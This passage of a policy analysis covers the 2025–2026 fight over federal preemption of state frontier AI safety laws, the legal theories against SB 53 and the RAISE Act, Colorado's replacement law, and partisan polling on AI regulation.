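| SB 53: report incidents within 15 days | Displaced | Displaced, because the federal 72 hours is stricter |
| SB 53: whistleblower protections | Survive | Survive |
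| RAISE Act: report incidents within 72 hours | Displaced | Adds little, because the federal deadline is the same |
| RAISE Act: describe safety practices "in detail" | Displaced | Survives if the federal requirements are less detailed |
| SB 315: yearly outside audit | Displaced | Adds little, because the federal audit is similar |
| A future state law with a 24-hour deadline | Blocked | Allowed |

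A federal floor would give developers little of the uniformity they want, because any state could add to the federal rules. Developers might still prefer it to the current situation if a strict federal law persuaded most states that they didn't need their own. For supporters of state laws, a floor would remove the main drawback of the July bill, because states could still pass stricter laws if the federal requirements were weak.

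H.R. 9925 expires when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but with 56 Senate seats they will need at least four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. They will also need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override his veto. Republicans who want a ceiling will need Democratic votes to bring a bill to the floor. Unless one side concedes on whether states can go further, the state laws will probably stay in force.

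## Can the President, federal agencies or the courts override the state laws?

President Trump cannot cancel a state law by executive order, and a federal agency can override one only if Congress has given the agency power over the subject. Courts can strike down state laws that violate the Constitution, and the best argument against SB 53 and the RAISE Act is probably that they force companies to speak. A year after Trump ordered his administration to fight state AI laws, no Justice Department suit over SB 53 was publicly known. The department's main case concerned a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, but Colorado replaced that law before any judge ruled on it.

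### What Trump ordered

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), on 11 December 2025, a few days after the second attempt at preemption in Congress failed. The order consists mainly of instructions to federal officials. Hendrix (2025) reports in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* that Trump called for "a central source of approval" for AI developers. The order doesn't create one, and the state frontier laws don't require anyone's approval.

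| Who must act | Instruction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court | 10 January 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Issue a notice denying some broadband money to states on the list | 11 March 2026 |
| All agencies | Consider similar conditions on their other grants | None |
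| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state AI laws | 11 March 2026 |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Start considering a national disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after Commerce identifies the onerous laws |
| White House advisers | Draft a law for Congress that would preempt conflicting state AI laws | None |

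The administration had proposed the funding condition and an FCC review in a July 2025 plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). In the same plan, the administration promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws.

A leaked draft of the order criticised SB 53, but the final version names only Colorado, according to DLA Piper (2025). SB 53 could still be a target, because Trump told the Commerce Department to look for laws that may violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to disclose information, and SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. The FCC's national standard would also cover much of what the frontier laws cover.

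The order exempts state laws on child safety, most aspects of data centres, and states' own purchase and use of AI, but only from the law that Trump's advisers were to draft for Congress. The Justice Department can still challenge a child safety law in court. In August 2026 it supported xAI's suit against Minnesota's ban on "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude images of people, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Such a ban protects children as well as adults.

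### Why an order cannot repeal a state law

The Constitution makes federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law. An executive order instructs the president's own administration and binds states only if a statute or the Constitution gives the president that power. In 2005 President George W. Bush directed state courts to reconsider the cases of Mexican prisoners because an international court had ruled in their favour. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court sided with Texas in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008).

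Presidents have more power over states in foreign affairs. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. It found that the law interfered with agreements the president had made with Germany and other countries. To use that precedent against SB 53, the administration would need to show that California was undermining a similar agreement. Trump's order refers to a race with adversaries, but it cites no agreement with them.

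The administration can use the order to bring lawsuits. Attorney General Pam Bondi created the Task Force on 9 January 2026 in a Justice Department memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). She repeated the order's suggested grounds for suing, including that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or conflict with federal regulations.

Companies must keep obeying a state law until a court blocks it. The executive order allows the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that the Commerce Department has not listed. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* therefore seems too strict in saying that Commerce must first refer a law to the Justice Department.

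### Can an agency override a state law?

The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Under its theory, a form of conflict preemption, a state that makes a developer alter a model's truthful answers is requiring the developer to deceive its customers, which federal law forbids.

On 1 July 2026, nearly four months after Trump's deadline, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comment on a policy statement setting out this theory. According to Broadband Breakfast, the proposal described a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Colorado had already repealed the law by then (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

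The privacy group EPIC told the FTC that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. EPIC is right that a policy statement can't do so, since it only explains how an agency interprets the law. If a state forced companies to deceive people, a court could still find that the state law conflicts with the federal statute itself. But preventing discrimination doesn't seem to require deception, since an employer could adjust a hiring model to avoid discrimination and tell applicants how the model ranks them.

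The theory is even less useful against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which require companies to describe their safety practices and report incidents but don't control how a model answers questions.

An FCC disclosure standard would threaten the frontier laws more directly, but the FCC's powers come from statutes about communications, such as telephone service and broadcasting. Congress has not given it general authority over AI models. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the agency could not impose a blanket ban on state net neutrality rules after disclaiming its own authority to impose such rules. The FCC would face a similar problem if it tried to block state rules on AI safety.

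Without a valid agency rule, the administration would need a federal statute that conflicts with SB 53, but Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI safety. The administration also can't rely on Trump's decision to revoke Biden's reporting rules. In 1988 the Supreme Court let Puerto Rico regulate petroleum prices after federal controls had ended, because preemption must be based on a federal statute or the Constitution. Conflict preemption is therefore a weak argument against the state frontier AI laws unless Congress passes something like the FRONTIER Act.

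### The interstate commerce argument

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts have inferred that states can't interfere too much with that trade even when Congress hasn't legislated, a limit known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts almost always strike down state laws that favour local businesses over competitors from other states. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), they strike down a law that treats both alike only if its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

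The most important recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers had been kept in cramped conditions. Almost all the pork eaten in California comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere had to pay for most of the changes. They argued that the Constitution forbids state laws that in practice control business outside the state. All nine justices rejected this as a general rule, which makes Trump's objection to laws that regulate "beyond State borders" much less likely to succeed in court.

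The farmers lost on the balancing test too, but the justices disagreed about why. Five thought the farmers had plausibly claimed a substantial burden on interstate trade. One of the five, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, still voted against them because she thought judges could not weigh a financial cost against a moral benefit such as animal welfare. So a challenger with a stronger case could still use the test.

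SB 53 should pass this test. The law treats developers alike wherever they are headquartered, and most of its duties fall on large companies, which have to pay staff to write documents and file reports. That burden is small compared with the harm the law tries to prevent. A challenger could reasonably reply that nobody has shown that these documents prevent catastrophes, but that doesn't establish that the burden is clearly excessive.

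The commerce argument would be stronger if California tried to regulate a company with almost no connection to the state. Suppose a Texas company trains a frontier model and uses it only in its Texas offices. SB 53, unlike the RAISE Act, has no explicit exception for such a company. A court could stop California from applying SB 53 to that company but still let the state enforce it against OpenAI or Google. The argument would also be stronger if states adopted incompatible testing rules, since a developer might then be unable to offer the same model nationwide.

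### Can a state make developers speak?

The First Amendment protects companies from being forced to speak as well as from being censored. States have the most freedom to require businesses to give customers factual, uncontroversial information about their products. Courts accept such rules if they reasonably serve a public interest and aren't unduly burdensome. Courts are much more suspicious when a state makes a company express an opinion on a disputed subject, and may require the state to prove that no less restrictive law would work.

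Two 2024 decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, show why SB 53 is vulnerable. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it took a similar view of a law requiring online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material, even though the state would have kept those reports confidential.

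A developer could argue that SB 53 also makes developers take a position on a disputed subject. Judging whether a model might contribute to a catastrophe is partly a matter of prediction, and some experts think the risk is exaggerated. The RAISE Act may be slightly more open to legal challenge because it requires developers to describe their practices "in detail".

California has good replies. SB 53 concerns dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas the 2024 cases involved companies' judgments about lawful speech. A developer can also say in its framework that it considers a risk negligible, so the law doesn't force it to state a belief it rejects. The duty to report incidents should be especially safe, because developers would be reporting facts about an event that has already happened.

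A closer case is before the Ninth Circuit, where xAI is challenging California's law on disclosing training data. A federal judge refused to block the law. By July 2026 xAI had appealed, and California was defending the law as serving "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. A decision for xAI would encourage challenges to SB 53, though SB 53 requires a different kind of disclosure, a plan for managing catastrophic risk rather than a list of data sources. New York and Illinois are in other circuits, so a Ninth Circuit decision would not bind the federal courts there.

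Even a successful challenge might remove only part of SB 53. A court could find the rules on published frameworks unconstitutional and leave the whistleblower protections in place, since those don't require companies to publish anything.

### The broadband money

Under the order, states with onerous AI laws would lose "non-deployment" funds from BEAD, a federal broadband programme. These funds are what is left after states pay to build networks.

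Congress can attach conditions to federal grants if the conditions are clearly stated, relate to the purpose of the grant, and don't put so much money at stake that states have no real choice but to accept. An agency needs authority from Congress to add a condition. That seems to be why the order applies the broadband condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

Trump also told the department to explain how differing state AI laws threaten broadband projects. An explanation would help the department argue that the condition relates to the grant, but a rule requiring OpenAI to publish a safety plan has very little to do with laying fibre-optic cable in rural areas. States could also point out that the Senate removed a similar condition from the 2025 budget bill. The vote doesn't prohibit the condition, but it weakens the argument that Congress wanted one.

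The Commerce Department may still have a practical advantage, because a state might have to sue for its money and wait. California can afford to wait longer than most. Its entire BEAD allocation was about $1.9 billion, and its yearly budget is more than $300 billion. AI investment has also helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

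The instruction on other grants could matter more. It tells agencies to consider limiting these grants to states that have no conflicting AI law or that sign a binding agreement not to enforce one while they receive the money. Each agency would need legal authority to impose this condition. Broadband Breakfast's review of the year, published on 29 November, described the BEAD condition but named no state that had lost money because of it.

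### Colorado changes its law

Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered "high-risk" systems that help make decisions about jobs, education and healthcare. It required developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and required businesses using the systems to assess their effects every year, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026). The law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026.

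xAI sued on 9 April. It argued that the law would force it to change what its model, Grok, tells people, and that Colorado was regulating conduct outside its borders. On 24 April the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case, its first intervention in a challenge to a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

The department argued that Colorado violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by making companies avoid unequal results for different races and sexes, even unintentional ones, while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. It used neither of the grounds named in Trump's order. The equal protection argument would not work against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because neither has rules about how AI treats people of different races or sexes.

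Three days later, after both sides asked for a delay, a magistrate judge paused enforcement without deciding whether the law was constitutional. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) set xAI's deadline to request an injunction at 28 days after the state finished writing detailed rules for the act or any replacement. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on that request, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

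Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. It drops the yearly assessments and focuses on telling people when automated systems materially influence important decisions about them. It also bars contracts that shift the cost of a company's own discrimination onto someone else (Holland & Knight, 2026). EPIC complained that Colorado had removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's challenge delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

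### Did pressure work without a ruling?

Federal pressure probably helped to narrow Colorado's law, but the state already had reasons to change it. Polis had signed the 2024 act with reservations, and legislators had been trying to revise it ever since, as CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports. According to Law and the Workplace's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026), a state working group published the outline of a narrower law on 17 March, more than three weeks before xAI sued. The lawsuits therefore can't have caused that proposal, though Trump's order had singled out Colorado three months earlier.

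The suits may have helped the replacement pass so quickly. Legislators also had to act before their session ended in May, and the old law was due to take effect in June. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) attributes the effort to replace the law partly to outside pressure. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) connects it to a wider worry about overregulation, and cites both Trump's efforts and the European Union's plan to delay its own AI Act.

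Colorado is a poor guide to what California or New York will do. Its law applied to employers, banks, hospitals and universities, many of which could tell their legislators how much the yearly assessments would cost. California's SB 53 places its main duties on a few very large developers, some of which have supported it. SB 53 was also in force before Colorado's law was due to begin, so the companies it covers had already paid to comply.

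States continued to enact frontier AI laws despite federal opposition. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed his order. Even in its weakened form, the act requires the kind of disclosure that Trump told the Commerce Department to look for in state laws. Pritzker signed Illinois's law five days after the FTC vote, and that law requires more of developers than California's does.

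States also used laws that would be harder for the federal campaign to attack. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general filed coordinated suits accusing OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. The suits relied on consumer protection laws, which apply to every business.

On 13 October, Attorney General Todd Blanche created a Super Intelligence Task Force at the Justice Department, which took over the earlier group's staff and open cases, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The earlier group's only job was to challenge state laws. That work now falls within one of the new task force's six aims, most of which concern crime, fraud and misuse by foreign governments, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The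 department can still sue states, but those lawsuits will have to compete with its other work on AI.

Utah is a closer example of pressure working against a frontier law. Fiefia withdrew his bill after the White House opposed it, and the Justice Department did not have to sue. Trump has more influence over Republican legislators in Utah than over Democrats in California, and stopping a bill is easier than making a state repeal a law.

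## Has AI safety become a partisan issue?

National Republican and Democratic leaders increasingly disagree on AI safety, but their voters have divided much less. In most polls, majorities of both parties want the government to regulate AI. Republican officials also disagree with one another, and some have fought the Trump administration over state laws. Democratic legislators write and pass nearly all the frontier bills, though a few Republicans have voted for them.

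### What Republican leaders have said

In its July 2024 platform, the Republican Party promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous" executive order on AI, complaining that it held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. The platform didn't mention the order's reporting requirement for developers of the largest models. That requirement ended when Trump revoked the whole order.

Vice President JD Vance addressed safety more directly in February 2025 at an international AI summit in Paris. He told other governments that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He also warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

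In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's main adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that the company was exaggerating the dangers of AI to get rules that would hurt its competitors. He also blamed it for a rush of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 a few weeks earlier. Large companies do sometimes welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, but SB 53's revenue threshold leaves most start-ups with little or nothing to do.

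By September 2026, some heads of AI companies wanted to slow down so that regulation could catch up. Trump resisted because he feared China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). That month he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026).

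About two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump signed a White House accord on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

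Illinois's SB 315 also requires outside audits, so the administration has accepted some of the precautions in the state laws. It disagrees with those states mainly about who may impose these precautions and whether companies can be punished for ignoring them.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic infuriated the administration early in 2026 by refusing to lift safeguards that prevent the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to Axios (2026). In late February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled it a supply-chain risk. The dispute was about what a government may do with a model it has bought, so a person could side with Anthropic and still oppose SB 53, or side with the administration and support the bill.

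In June the administration's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposed export controls on Anthropic, and the confrontation led to the takedown of its Fable and Mythos models (Axios *AI+ Government*, 2026). Amazon had raised concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios described the controls as effectively a licensing regime that could eventually affect other developers. SB 53 does not give California a comparable power to restrict models.

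The administration opposes general rules that apply to every developer in advance, but it has intervened against a particular company, with few published standards for doing so. It is therefore not simply against government control of AI. Its officials also disagree with one another. One source told Axios that people saw Bessent as "the more reasonable actor" compared with Hegseth, who had publicly shown his disdain for Anthropic. Bessent was also clashing with the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, over how to respond to advanced AI.

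### Republicans who want rules, and Democrats who want fewer

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has proposed stricter controls than any state has enacted. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in Energy Department testing before release. That autumn, Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser, both signed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe.

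Other Republican critics of the administration care more about children, artists or states' rights than about catastrophe. Senator Marsha Blackburn helped defeat the 2025 moratorium because it threatened Tennessee's protections for musicians. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida opposes federal preemption and promoted an AI "bill of rights" that failed (POLITICO, *Poll*, 2026). Governor Spencer Cox of Utah has defended states' authority to regulate AI, especially to protect children. Seventeen Republican governors publicly opposed the moratorium (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 2025).

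These politicians can block preemption together without agreeing on what the law should require of frontier developers. For example, a governor who wants to keep a law on children's chatbots may have no opinion about whether OpenAI should publish a safety framework.

Democrats also disagree among themselves. Pelosi, Lofgren and Khanna opposed SB 1047, Newsom vetoed it, and Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower law to replace Colorado's AI Act. When congressional Republicans were trying to override state AI laws in December 2025, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries avoided taking a position, saying the question "hasn't been brought to the leadership level yet", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025).

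The Democrats have won Congress but haven't settled on an approach to AI. According to Lau and colleagues, Jeffries was open to a select committee on AI by October 2026, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own authority. Chuck Schumer remained Senate Democratic leader on 1 December by defeating Chris Van Hollen, who supported a joint committee on AI. Schumer had not said what he thought of the idea. Nationally, then, the Democratic leadership's position on state AI laws is much vaguer than the Trump administration's fairly definite one.

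### How legislators have voted

SB 53 lost Republican votes as it changed from a bill about whistleblowers and public computing into one that regulated developers. The California Senate passed the early version 37 to 0 in May 2025. Republicans held ten of the 40 seats, so at least seven Republicans voted yes.

Nine Democrats and three Republicans on the Assembly's judiciary committee voted for SB 53 on 1 July, and nobody voted against it, according to Plural Policy's *Vote on SB 53* (2025). Wiener amended the bill a week later. When the privacy committee voted on 16 July, nine Democrats and one Republican, Diane Dixon, voted yes, while two Democrats and three Republicans did not vote, according to Plural Policy. The two committees have different members, so the drop in Republican yes votes doesn't reliably show the effect of the amendments.

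The Senate approved the final bill 29 to 8 in September, with three members absent or not voting, according to LegiScan. At most three of the eight opponents could have missed the Senate's vote in May, so at least five senators switched from yes to no. The eight opponents were probably all Republicans, though the totals don't confirm this. If they were, most of the party's senators opposed the final bill.

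The Assembly was less clearly divided. It passed the bill 59 to 7, with 14 members not voting. Republicans held 20 of the 80 seats, so even if they cast all seven no votes, 13 of them did not vote against SB 53. FastDemocracy lists Dixon and another Republican, Kate Sanchez, as voting for it. But a bill needs a majority of all Assembly members to pass, so members can make passage harder by not voting, without openly opposing the bill.

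SB 1047 also had some Republican support a year earlier, although it would have imposed more on developers. ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* quotes the Republican Assembly member Devon Mathis, who wanted large technology companies to follow "some kind of a rule, not a lot, but something". He worried about power grids and water systems failing.

New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act with votes from both parties. Democrats in Illinois had large enough majorities to pass SB 315 alone, so its passage isn't evidence that Republicans supported it. Republican votes weren't needed in any of the three states, so they are a fairly good sign of what Republicans thought but a poor guide to how they would vote if their votes decided the outcome.

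Members of Congress from both parties have put their names to frontier safety efforts. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act together, though they have since disagreed over preemption. In November 2026, House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. It had more than two dozen members and planned to help write bills and to advise Congress after AI systems malfunction or are compromised, according to Lau and colleagues. But members risk very little by joining a caucus. A recorded vote on the FRONTIER Act would be much better evidence of bipartisan support, and there hasn't been one.

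Local officials had already begun to divide by party before Trump returned to office. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which reports surveys from 2022 and 2023, found that Republicans consistently supported government regulation less than Democrats did, and that they also gave less support to AI safety policies. The two parties differed less over what AI would do, so the disagreement was largely about government. By 2023 most Republican officials in the survey supported regulation too, which suggested that the gap might be shrinking.

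### What voters think

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The table shows the share in each party who answered "more concerned", as reported in Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). Each party's figures include independents who lean towards it.

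| Year | Democrats | Republicans | More worried party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 45% | Republicans, by 14 points |
| 2022 | 31% | 45% | Republicans, by 14 |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% | Republicans, by 13 |
| 2024 | 46% | 55% | Republicans, by 9 |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% | Nearly equal |
| 2026 | 56% | 49% | Democrats, by 7 |

The samples are large. Pew surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025, for example (Pew Research Center, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 2025). Most of the change came from people with strong ideological views. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell 14 points among conservative Republicans, but barely changed among moderates in both parties.

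Pew's question covers AI broadly, from chatbots at work to deepfakes, so it can't show whether the parties disagree about catastrophic risk. Polls about losing control of AI show less difference. In the AP-NORC poll, published in October 2026, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and most people in both parties agreed. Narrative Strategies, a public affairs firm, asked 1,033 registered voters in June which of several things concerned them about AI. Humans losing control of powerful systems concerned 50% of Republicans and 44% of Democrats. That gap is small enough to be chance in a poll of this size, but the results give no sign that losing control is mainly a Democratic concern.

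Democratic and Republican voters differ more about the speed of AI development. The Los Angeles Times reports an AP-NORC poll in which about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. YouGov (2026) found a smaller gap in an earlier poll that ended on 1 June, in which 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In July the figures were 68% and 56%, according to YouGov. The gap may be growing, but AP-NORC worded its question differently, and the figures for each party can easily be several points off.

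AI regulation has majority support in both parties, but the size of the gap between them depends heavily on the question. In January 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, asked about compulsory safety measures and government approval before release, and found no gap, according to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. Gallup asked whether safety rules were worth slower progress, and Fox News asked whether protecting the public mattered more than innovation (*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026)). Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) shows the widest gap, which is over whether the government has done too little.

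| Survey | Position | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, January 2025, 1,228 people | Require safety measures and approval before release | 74% | 74% |
| Eichen and colleagues, April 2025, nationally representative | Government should strictly regulate AI | 66% | 54% |
| Gallup, 2025, nationally representative | Keep rules on safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% |
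| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026, 1,330 adults | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% |
| Fox News, May 2026, 1,002 registered voters | Put protecting the public ahead of innovation | 83% | 77% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026, 1,320 adults | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% |

The Annenberg gap of 22 points is too large to be chance. But respondents were judging the current government, so Republicans who trust Trump have a reason to answer "about the right amount" whatever they think of AI. Confidence in federal regulation shows a similar pattern. Pew Research Center found that in March 2025, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of all adults. A year later, Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reported that Democrats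 had become the more doubtful party. Between Annenberg's two surveys, the share of Republicans who wanted more regulation also rose slightly, and only 9% thought the government had done too much.

Eichen and colleagues concluded that party had no significant effect on support for strict regulation once they adjusted for people's race, education, gender, income, ideology and age. But conservatives are mostly Republicans and liberals are mostly Democrats, so adjusting for ideology removed much of what divides the parties. The unadjusted gap of 12 points is a better answer to whether ordinary Republicans and Democrats differ.

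Few Democrats or Republicans want the states to lead on AI, but few voters want to bar them from regulating it. In an Annenberg survey in early 2026, 15% of each party wanted state governments to take the lead, while 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans preferred the federal government. In June, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reported that 16% of 1,007 likely voters, and 20% of Republicans, would bar states from regulating AI. Half wanted states to act until Congress did. The institute is an advocate, but its findings are compatible with Annenberg's, since someone can prefer a federal law and want a state law in the meantime.

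Democrats and Republicans in the Fox News poll disagreed most sharply about whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries. Six in ten Democrats wanted coordination, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act alone. The international agreements central to the early governance plans would therefore face more partisan disagreement from the start than a domestic safety rule would.

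Neither party has convinced many voters that it would handle AI better. In April 2026, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a gap within the margin of error (Fox News, 2026). When an NBC News poll a month earlier let people reject both parties, a third said both were inadequate on AI and another 24% saw little difference between them (The Washington Times, 2026). Only about half of people who identify with a party told AP-NORC that their own party was better equipped to handle AI.

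### Do voters follow their leaders?

People often adopt their party's position on subjects they know little about. *Party over Policy* (Cohen, 2003) tested this by showing students a generous or a strict welfare programme and telling some of them which party supported it. Liberal students supported even the strict programme when they thought Democrats did, and conservative students supported even the generous one when they thought Republicans did. Most of them denied that the party label had influenced them.

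Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope found something similar with real voters in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019). They asked people about several policies, telling some that Trump supported the liberal option and others that he supported the conservative one. Many Republicans moved toward whichever option they were told he supported, especially those who knew less about politics.

Neither experiment concerned AI, but the same effect seems likely with frontier safety, because few voters know what a safety framework is. Researchers could test this by describing SB 53 to everyone in a survey, telling a random half that Trump's administration opposes laws like it, and comparing how Republicans in the two halves respond. The polls that show 70% or 80% support mostly describe a policy without saying who opposes it, so they probably overstate the support that would survive a campaign.

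There is also some real-world evidence, though it is harder to interpret. In Axios and Harris's annual reputation poll, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Republicans warmed to AI companies, relative to Democrats, after Trump embraced the industry. The gap for Anthropic was one point in 2026, after months of attacks by the administration. The attacks may have had little effect, or they may have deprived Anthropic of the goodwill that Republicans were giving its competitors. The poll can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that voters don't see AI companies as a single group.

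### The comparison with climate change

Climate change shows how quickly broad agreement can disappear. In his 1988 campaign, George H. W. Bush promised to fight the greenhouse effect. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. About half of Republicans and half of Democrats then believed that global warming had already begun. Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright's *A Widening Gap* (2008) reports that by 2008 about four in ten Republicans and three in four Democrats believed this. By then, party leaders had taken opposing sides, and conservative think tanks and fossil fuel companies had spent years promoting doubt about global warming.

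If AI follows the same course as climate change, leaders will divide before most voters do, and among voters, those who follow politics most closely will move first. Pew's figures fit this prediction well, because liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans account for most of the change since 2023. The climate case also shows that the parties can split on an issue after a lopsided Senate vote, so the 99 to 1 vote on the AI moratorium is little assurance that they won't split over AI.

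The comparison fits less well on money and geography. Oil, gas and coal employ many people in Republican states, so politicians there had strong local reasons to defend them. The leading AI developers are mostly in Democratic California, and data centres are the part of the industry that Republican voters are most likely to encounter locally. Between Annenberg's two surveys in 2026, opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 39% to 54% among Republicans and from 57% to 69% among Democrats. AI companies are also more divided over regulation than fossil fuel companies were. Anthropic supported SB 53, and OpenAI eventually endorsed the Illinois law.

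Job losses could make AI safety more or less partisan. Pew found in 2026 that 75% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans expected AI to reduce employment over the next 20 years. Two years earlier, Republicans had been the more pessimistic party. If layoffs come, people in both parties will feel them directly, whereas most Americans did not feel climate change directly in the 1990s. But a worker who blames AI for losing his job may want retraining or a ban on driverless lorries, and may have no interest in safety rules such as incident reporting.

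Climate opinion took about a decade to divide this far, and by December 2026 Trump had been back in office for less than two years, so it is too early to conclude that opinion on AI will not divide along party lines too.

### A party divide, or a fight with the administration?

AI safety has arguably already become a partisan issue. All three states with frontier safety laws were under full Democratic control when they passed them. The Trump administration has fought state AI laws since December 2025. Democrats have also become more worried about AI, while Republicans have become less worried.

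Another interpretation is that the administration and its industry allies are on one side, with most Democrats and many Republicans on the other. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argues that Trump's order against state laws defied voters in Republican as well as Democratic states, "scrambling political positions around the technology". Dean Ball, the lead author of the administration's AI plan, told POLITICO that Republican voters mostly don't accept that having no regulation is best. Republican politicians disagree among themselves too, as the White House had to fight Republicans in Utah to stop a frontier bill.

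The second interpretation fits the evidence better for now, particularly the polls and the defeat of preemption in Congress. It needs qualifying, though, because several developers have supported state laws that the administration dislikes. It also overstates the Republican opposition. Republicans who disagree with Trump have helped to stop Congress from overriding state laws, but no state under Republican control has enacted a frontier safety law. DeSantis's proposal failed and Doug Fiefia withdrew his.

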